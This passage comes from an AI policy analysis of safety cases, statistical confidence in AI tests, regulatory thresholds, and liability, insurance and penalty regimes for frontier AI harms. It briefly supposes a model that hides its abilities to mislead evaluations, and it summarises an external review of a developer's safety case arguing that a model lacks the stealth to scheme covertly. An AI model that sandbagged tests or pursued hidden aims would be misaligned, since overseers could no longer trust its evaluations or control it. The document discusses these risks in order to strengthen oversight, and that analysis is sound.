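A weakness shared by both studies removes much of this gain. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model hides its ability, which would mislead both studies, and that the remaining doubts are independent. Overall confidence is about 95%, and further studies with the same weakness could not raise it above that. If the doubts overlap completely, the second study adds nothing and confidence stays at 90%. A regulator should therefore prefer a second source of evidence that could fail only for different reasons, even if it is weaker than the first.

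Bloomfield and Rushby have another rule for arguments that divide the risk into separate situations, which is to average the confidence in the claims about each situation, weighted by its share of the risk. In their example, three situations carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the confidence in the claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. This is the right calculation if only one of the situations will arise. A widely used AI model would probably meet all three, and the chance that all three claims are true is only 68% if they are independent. Assessors who agree on every input can therefore reach very different totals by choosing different rules.

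### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of numerical confidence value it mainly for finding weak points and comparing arguments. In the seven-part example, one defeater was evidence that new attacks can go unnoticed for weeks, and another was evidence that companies under pressure don't follow their shutdown plans. Barrett and colleagues assumed some plausible improvements and found that disproving the first would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while disproving the second would raise it to only 20%. A developer with limited time could use that comparison to decide what to investigate first, even if it didn't trust the 17% estimate.

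Verbal estimates of probability can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that US officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 understood "fair chance" in different ways. Their example of misleading numbers is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986. Engineers had worried about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

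Critics doubt that the numbers mean anything. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce worked examples from published methods, mostly without success, and found that some methods gave implausible results. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) summarises that work and reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real safety cases. Thirteen viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some critics argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust numbers elsewhere in engineering would trust this one too. Another wondered how to defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator.

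The interviews are better evidence of what practitioners believe than of how well the methods work. The researchers recruited the 19 interviewees through their own professional contacts, and only two had used a numerical method on a real system. One of them liked it, and the other's opinion was unclear. All 19 relied on some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters. One interviewee's organisation had written safety cases for several releases of a product before it started searching for defeaters. It then found about 25 problems that it had missed, without needing probabilities.

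Many interviewees also worried about the extra work. Diemert and Weber estimate that applying a numerical method to a case with about 350 parts would take an average of 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. The lowest estimate is for a method they designed. They assume that an assessor needs five minutes to judge each piece of evidence, which seems far too little time to decide whether testers have drawn out everything a frontier model can do.

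Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the six reviewers graded the strength of the evidence in words rather than numbers. The inputs to a numerical estimate were too subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was over whether the tests measured the right thing. The reviewers found "moderate" support for the claim that the model did badly on DeepMind's tests of stealth, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked the stealth to cause harm in use.

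The reviewers also questioned DeepMind's assumption that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm, an objection that better test scores could not have answered. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to hide it.

On this evidence, regulators should require developers to quantify claims that rest on trials, and should use overall confidence figures only to compare arguments or find their weak points. A rule such as "95% confidence in the whole case" would reward developers for optimistic guesses and short arguments.

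### How a regulator could write the demand

The regulator could set a different kind of requirement for each kind of claim. For a model whose developer makes the inability argument about cyberattacks, the rule might look like this:

| Claim | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| The model solves fewer than 1% of a defined class of hacking tasks | 459 independent trials with no successes (99% confidence), or a longer plan with the same consumer's risk |
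| The tasks are no harder than real attacks | A written reason, reviewed by outside experts |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | A description of their methods, and results from a model known to have the skill |
| The company would respond in time to a new kind of attack | Records of unannounced shutdown drills, and the name of the person with authority to switch the model off |

The number in the first row gives no protection unless the developer can justify the second and third. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because testers can study what attackers know. They see no way yet to justify them for a model that acts by itself, because it might find a route to harm that no human has considered. They would not let a developer use the test to argue that a model is safe without good reasons for each assumption.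 The developer would have to rely on other evidence, such as limits on what the model can access.

Evidence for a safety case can come from any stage of a model's life. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who study safety-critical systems, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases concentrate too much on tests just before release. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and tests are only one step in showing that it is safe. An AI developer could similarly document that it removed dangerous material from the training data. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyberattack template for giving evidence for its claim about new kinds of attack without explaining why that evidence is enough.

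The regulator should also ask what would invalidate the case. An inability argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and the DeepMind reviewers point out that developers are actively working to add some of them. A case might therefore expire when a later version solves its first task, or when users gain access to a new tool.

People can produce a complete safety case without fully understanding it, particularly if an AI model wrote much of it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that the person who approves a release should show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict how new evidence would change it. That person would also have to record what they don't understand. The proposal includes example tests, but nobody has yet tried them on real decision-makers.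 A regulator could start by asking for the list of what the decision-maker doesn't understand, which takes little work but would be hard to write without having read the safety case.

### A fixed threshold or one the developer justifies

A regulator could set one tolerable failure rate for every developer, or let each developer propose its own and defend it, much as the EU Code does. A fixed threshold is more predictable, because two companies with the same results get the same answer. Judging a developer's own threshold takes longer and depends more on the reviewers. One round of reviewing the DeepMind safety case took about four person-months.

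Developers can game both fixed thresholds and thresholds they justify themselves. Under a fixed threshold, they might choose easy tasks, count each probe in one campaign as a separate trial, or train the model on questions like those in the test. Once the model passed, they would have no reason to make it any safer. Developers who justify their own thresholds can do all of this and also argue about the number and the definition of harm. The DeepMind case never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose a definition.

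A threshold that the developer justifies can fit the hazard more closely, for example by accounting for who can use the model. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into rigid standards, because the main advantage of a safety case is that its argument can be tailored to a particular system and setting. British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and British law generally sets a goal and leaves companies to show how they meet it.

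The standards for aircraft software and cars, which require more rigorous work at each higher level of risk, suggest a compromise. An AI regulator could set a maximum failure rate and a minimum confidence level for each combination of hazard and type of access, such as help with cyberattacks from a model open to the public. Developers would have to justify the class they chose and every assumption behind their tests. To keep developers from only meeting these limits, the regulator could add the British requirement to reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

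Some developers will have good reasons to ask for a different limit. The regulator could consider such requests only before testing begins, and publish the reasons with the decision. Martino Lena suggests that comparable records of developers' judgments would let the EU's AI Office see which companies are consistent outliers. A company that repeatedly asked for looser limits than its competitors would then have to justify them.

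## Who bears the residual risk

The *residual risk* is the risk that a model will still cause harm after it has passed its tests and its safeguards are in place. A stricter limit leaves less of this risk with the public, but it puts more of the burden on developers and on the people who would have benefited from an earlier release.

The earlier misuse example had 10,000 dangerous requests a year and a 1% chance that a harmful answer leads to a damaging event. The table assumes each event does $1 billion of damage and compares three limits, each with a zero-failure test at 95% confidence.

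| Tolerable failure rate | Average yearly harm from a model exactly at the limit | Chance that a model with a 0.01% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | 74% |
| 0.01% | $10 million | 5% |
| 0.001% | $1 million | Almost none |

The model in the last column would cause $10 million of harm a year on average. Under the loosest limit, it would probably go on sale, and the public would bear that harm. Under the strictest limit, the developer would lose the revenue, and a hospital couldn't use the model to find flaws in its own software. If the developer and its customers would have gained more than $10 million a year, the strictest limit makes society poorer on average, although the people harmed by a release are often not those who gain from it.

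### People who never agreed to the plan

A company that buys fuses agrees to the sampling plan. It knows its consumer's risk, can ask for a lower price in return, and can send back a bad lot or change suppliers.

A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack did not agree to bear that risk. The patient didn't choose the model, saved no money from its use and has no product to return. A developer's terms of service bind only its customers, and a contract may leave even customers with the loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses caused by its AI agent.

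A legislature can accept a risk on behalf of its own citizens, as Congress did with nuclear power, but not on behalf of people abroad. Compensation can at least spare victims the cost of a risk that other people chose, though it doesn't replace their consent.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under *negligence*, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under a test the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, reasonable care requires a precaution if its cost is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the size of that harm.

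Under negligence law, victims bear the residual risk when a developer has taken reasonable care. Suppose another month of expert attacks on a model would lower the yearly chance of an event causing $1 billion of harm by one percentage point, preventing $10 million of expected harm. If that month cost $2 million, a developer that skipped it would be negligent. If it cost $20 million, skipping it would be reasonable, and anyone harmed as a result would get no compensation.

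Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. If a developer expects to pay $100 million a year at a failure rate of 0.1% and $10 million at 0.01%, it has a reason to spend up to $90 million a year to reach the lower rate, even if the regulator would accept the higher one.

Victims still have to connect their injury to the model. If a criminal used the model's answer, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the harm or could have found the same instructions elsewhere. Current US lawsuits mostly concern harm to users, where the connection is more direct. Tech Justice Law Project, a legal advocacy group, lists active cases against OpenAI and the chatbot company Character Technologies. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) mentions a suit against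 OpenAI over a teenager's fatal overdose.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. According to Inside Privacy, the directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, extends this liability to AI and other software, and covers psychological harm. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* adds that claimants gain rights to see evidence and can benefit from new presumptions that a product was defective or caused the harm. Reed Smith notes that companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

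The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service from that date (Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025)), so models already on sale mostly stay under older rules. Some countries may also miss the deadline. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company.

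Only individuals can claim under the directive, and purely financial losses don't count. If an attack shuts down a hospital, an injured patient might have a claim, but the hospital would not. The directive's preamble also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that a model's answers, such as instructions for a weapon, are information too. Courts have yet to rule on that argument.

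Developers can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has removed this defence. A failure too rare for any practical test to find might qualify. The relevant knowledge includes what becomes known while the manufacturer still controls the product, so the defence should be weaker for a model the developer hosts and monitors than for one whose weights people have downloaded.

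The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) still allows other claims under national law, including those based on contract or fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, then withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules. The parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

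### Insurance and its AI exclusions

Liability helps victims only if the developer can pay, and companies usually insure against large claims. Insurance could also reward testing. If a developer has shown only that its failure rate is below 0.1%, an insurer covering a $1 billion event in the misuse example might have to charge $100 million a year. If more trials showed the rate was below 0.01%, the premium could fall to about $10 million.

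Insurers have been moving away from covering this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 (Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Individual insurers decide whether to use it, and Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2026), has seen more of them asking state regulators for permission to do so.

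Claims over a single model could all arrive together, which is one reason for insurers to be cautious. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. Its expected cost is $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never face more than 20 in a year, which would cost $200 million. If one flaw in a shared model triggers every claim at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money available to cover the bad year.

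In its October 2026 Form S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the US public, Anthropic warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company's admission that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than a catastrophic incident would cause. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties'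 losses.

A regulator could make insurance compulsory, as most places do for drivers, by refusing to approve a model until its developer showed that it could pay claims up to a set amount. This would protect victims up to that amount and give insurers a reason to examine the tests. But if no insurer would sell the policy, the requirement would amount to a ban. Lowering the amount until an insurer agreed would leave the largest losses uncovered.

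### Nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident. Each operator of a large reactor now has to buy $500 million of insurance for its site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, including a surcharge for legal costs. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. After a serious accident, victims don't have to prove negligence.

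The industry's liability stops there. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims, but has not promised any particular amount. The Three Mile Island accident cost insurers only about $71 million. In 2016, Japan's government expected compensation for Fukushima to reach 7.9 trillion yen, then about $70 billion, or more than four times the American limit.

A pool of AI developers would give each of them a financial interest in the others' safety, but it would be small. The nuclear pool draws on more than 90 reactors, whereas five frontier developers paying $1 billion each would raise only $5 billion.

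The US scheme for vaccine injuries spreads the cost over everyone who is vaccinated. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a childhood vaccine drove two of its three American manufacturers out of the market. The third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that pays without proof of fault. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a vaccine against three diseases is taxed $2.25. The fund pays $250,000 for a death and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, with no fixed limit on medical costs and lost earnings.

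A similar levy on AI could compensate people for fairly common harms without years of litigation, but it would build up too slowly to cover a catastrophe. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. A 1% levy on revenue at that rate would take about 31 years to raise $10 billion. The vaccine scheme also lists recognised injuries and how soon each should appear, so many claimants do not have to prove the cause. No such list exists for AI, and tracing a cyberattack to one model may be impossible.

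### Penalties under the state laws

The three US state laws on frontier AI set these maximum fines:

| Law | First violation | Each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million |

The California figure comes from State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York figures from IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and the Illinois figures from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Lawmakers had considered larger amounts. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records a cut in California's figure from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes cuts in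 New York's from $10 million and $30 million to the present amounts.

Like California and New York, Illinois sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A $1 million fine is 0.1% of $1 billion, or less than $20,000 for each person killed or seriously injured. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged $1 million about every 16 minutes.

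The comparison is slightly unfair because these fines punish failures to publish, report or follow the company's own safety framework, so a developer that complied fully and still caused a disaster would owe no fine under these laws. Fines for breaking a framework may also encourage weaker promises, since a company that commits to 3,000 trials and runs 2,000 risks a penalty it could have avoided by never naming a number.

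The fines also do not compensate anyone. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sends them to a fund run by the state's attorney general and gives victims no new right to sue. But it preserves their rights under other laws, and California's act has a similar provision, so neither law protects a compliant developer from an ordinary injury claim.

### Should a pass protect the developer from lawsuits?

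Developers that submit to a regulator's test may want legal protection in return. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, offered developers a defence against some injury claims if a licensed private body had certified their models.

Supporters of such a shield argue that it would reward developers for complying and let them know in advance what the law requires. Without one, a company could meet the regulator's limit and still have a jury decide, after an accident, that the limit was too loose. A jury sees the injured person but not the people the model helped, whereas a regulator can weigh both. The vaccine makers' withdrawal shows that liability can drive useful products off the market. Lawsuits can also discourage testing, since records of failed trials may be used as evidence against the company that ran them.

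The case against a liability shield is that it would move the residual risk to victims. A model that passes a 299-trial test could still have a failure rate close to 1%. With 10,000 dangerous requests a year, it would give nearly 100 harmful answers, and under a full shield, anyone injured as a result would have no legal claim. The developer would also have less reason to look for failures the test missed.

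In US law, a medical device maker's protection from lawsuits depends partly on how the FDA reviewed the device. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval blocks most state-law claims that a device's design or label was unsafe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one, because that process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each full approval review and about 20 on each equivalence review. By the same logic, a developer should not be protected from liability claims over a model that qualified only by comparison with a safe reference model.

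Makers of brand-name drugs get much less protection from lawsuits, even though the drugs go through extensive trials. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court allowed a musician who had lost an arm after an injection to sue over the drug's FDA-approved warning. It reasoned that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA, particularly after release, and that lawsuits can uncover hazards. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the court blocked similar claims against makers of generics because the law requires them to copy the brand's label, so a patient's right to sue can depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand or the generic.

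When the law shields a manufacturer from lawsuits, others can be left with the losses, as happened in Michigan with the painkiller Vioxx. The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims. But Michigan had protected the makers of FDA-approved drugs from nearly all such suits since the 1990s, and in 2011 one of its courts rejected the state's own attempt to recover money it had spent on Vioxx. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023.

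These cases depended largely on the wording of particular statutes, so they don't establish which approach makes products safer. They show that protecting companies from lawsuits can leave people without compensation when the approval process misses a danger. Vaccine makers also have strong protection, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that people can't sue them over a vaccine's design, but Congress had already created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines.

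AI tests currently offer a weaker basis for a liability shield than drug or device approval does. A legislature that wanted to reward compliance could instead treat a pass as evidence of reasonable care, but only for the hazards and conditions the test covered. It could withdraw that benefit from a developer that concealed results or ignored later warnings. Victims could still bring strict-liability claims, which don't depend on how careful the developer was.

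### Harm that no developer could pay for

Even strict liability without any shield does not make a developer bear the full harm if that harm exceeds its assets and insurance. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $20 million, so the public bears the other $80 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be worth its cost to society, but the developer would save money by going without it.

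The gap between the harm and what a developer could pay is much wider when people die. US transport officials value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, a million deaths would be a loss of $13 trillion, far more than any developer or insurer could pay, and no payment could compensate the people who died.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed collecting part of the missing money in advance, by adding punitive damages when a smaller incident shows that a developer took a risk of uninsurable harm. In the example, if one such incident happened each year, $80 million in punitive damages each time would make the developer's expected cost equal the expected harm. But courts would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the victim's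 actual loss, so a minor incident could not support an award that large.

Others want courts to prevent the harm instead. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They allege that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. The complaint (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026) also alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and cites Anthropic's warning about insurance as evidence of how large the harm could be. To win, the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge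 to halt much of an industry because of harm that has mostly not yet happened.

A regulator might set a somewhat looser threshold for harm that a developer and its insurers could fully cover, provided the developer proves it has that cover. Victims would be paid, and the developer would still gain by reducing failures further. A promise to pay does not justify a looser threshold for harm beyond that amount.

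When the regulator chooses a confidence level, it should also count the whole loss, including the part the developer couldn't pay. If delaying a safe model costs $100 million, the loss ratio in the $100 billion example is 1,000, but it falls to 200 if the calculation includes only what the developer could pay. With even prior odds, those ratios justify confidence levels of about 99.9% and 99.5%. At a 1% limit on the failure rate, a zero-failure test would need 688 trials for the higher confidence level and 528 for the lower.
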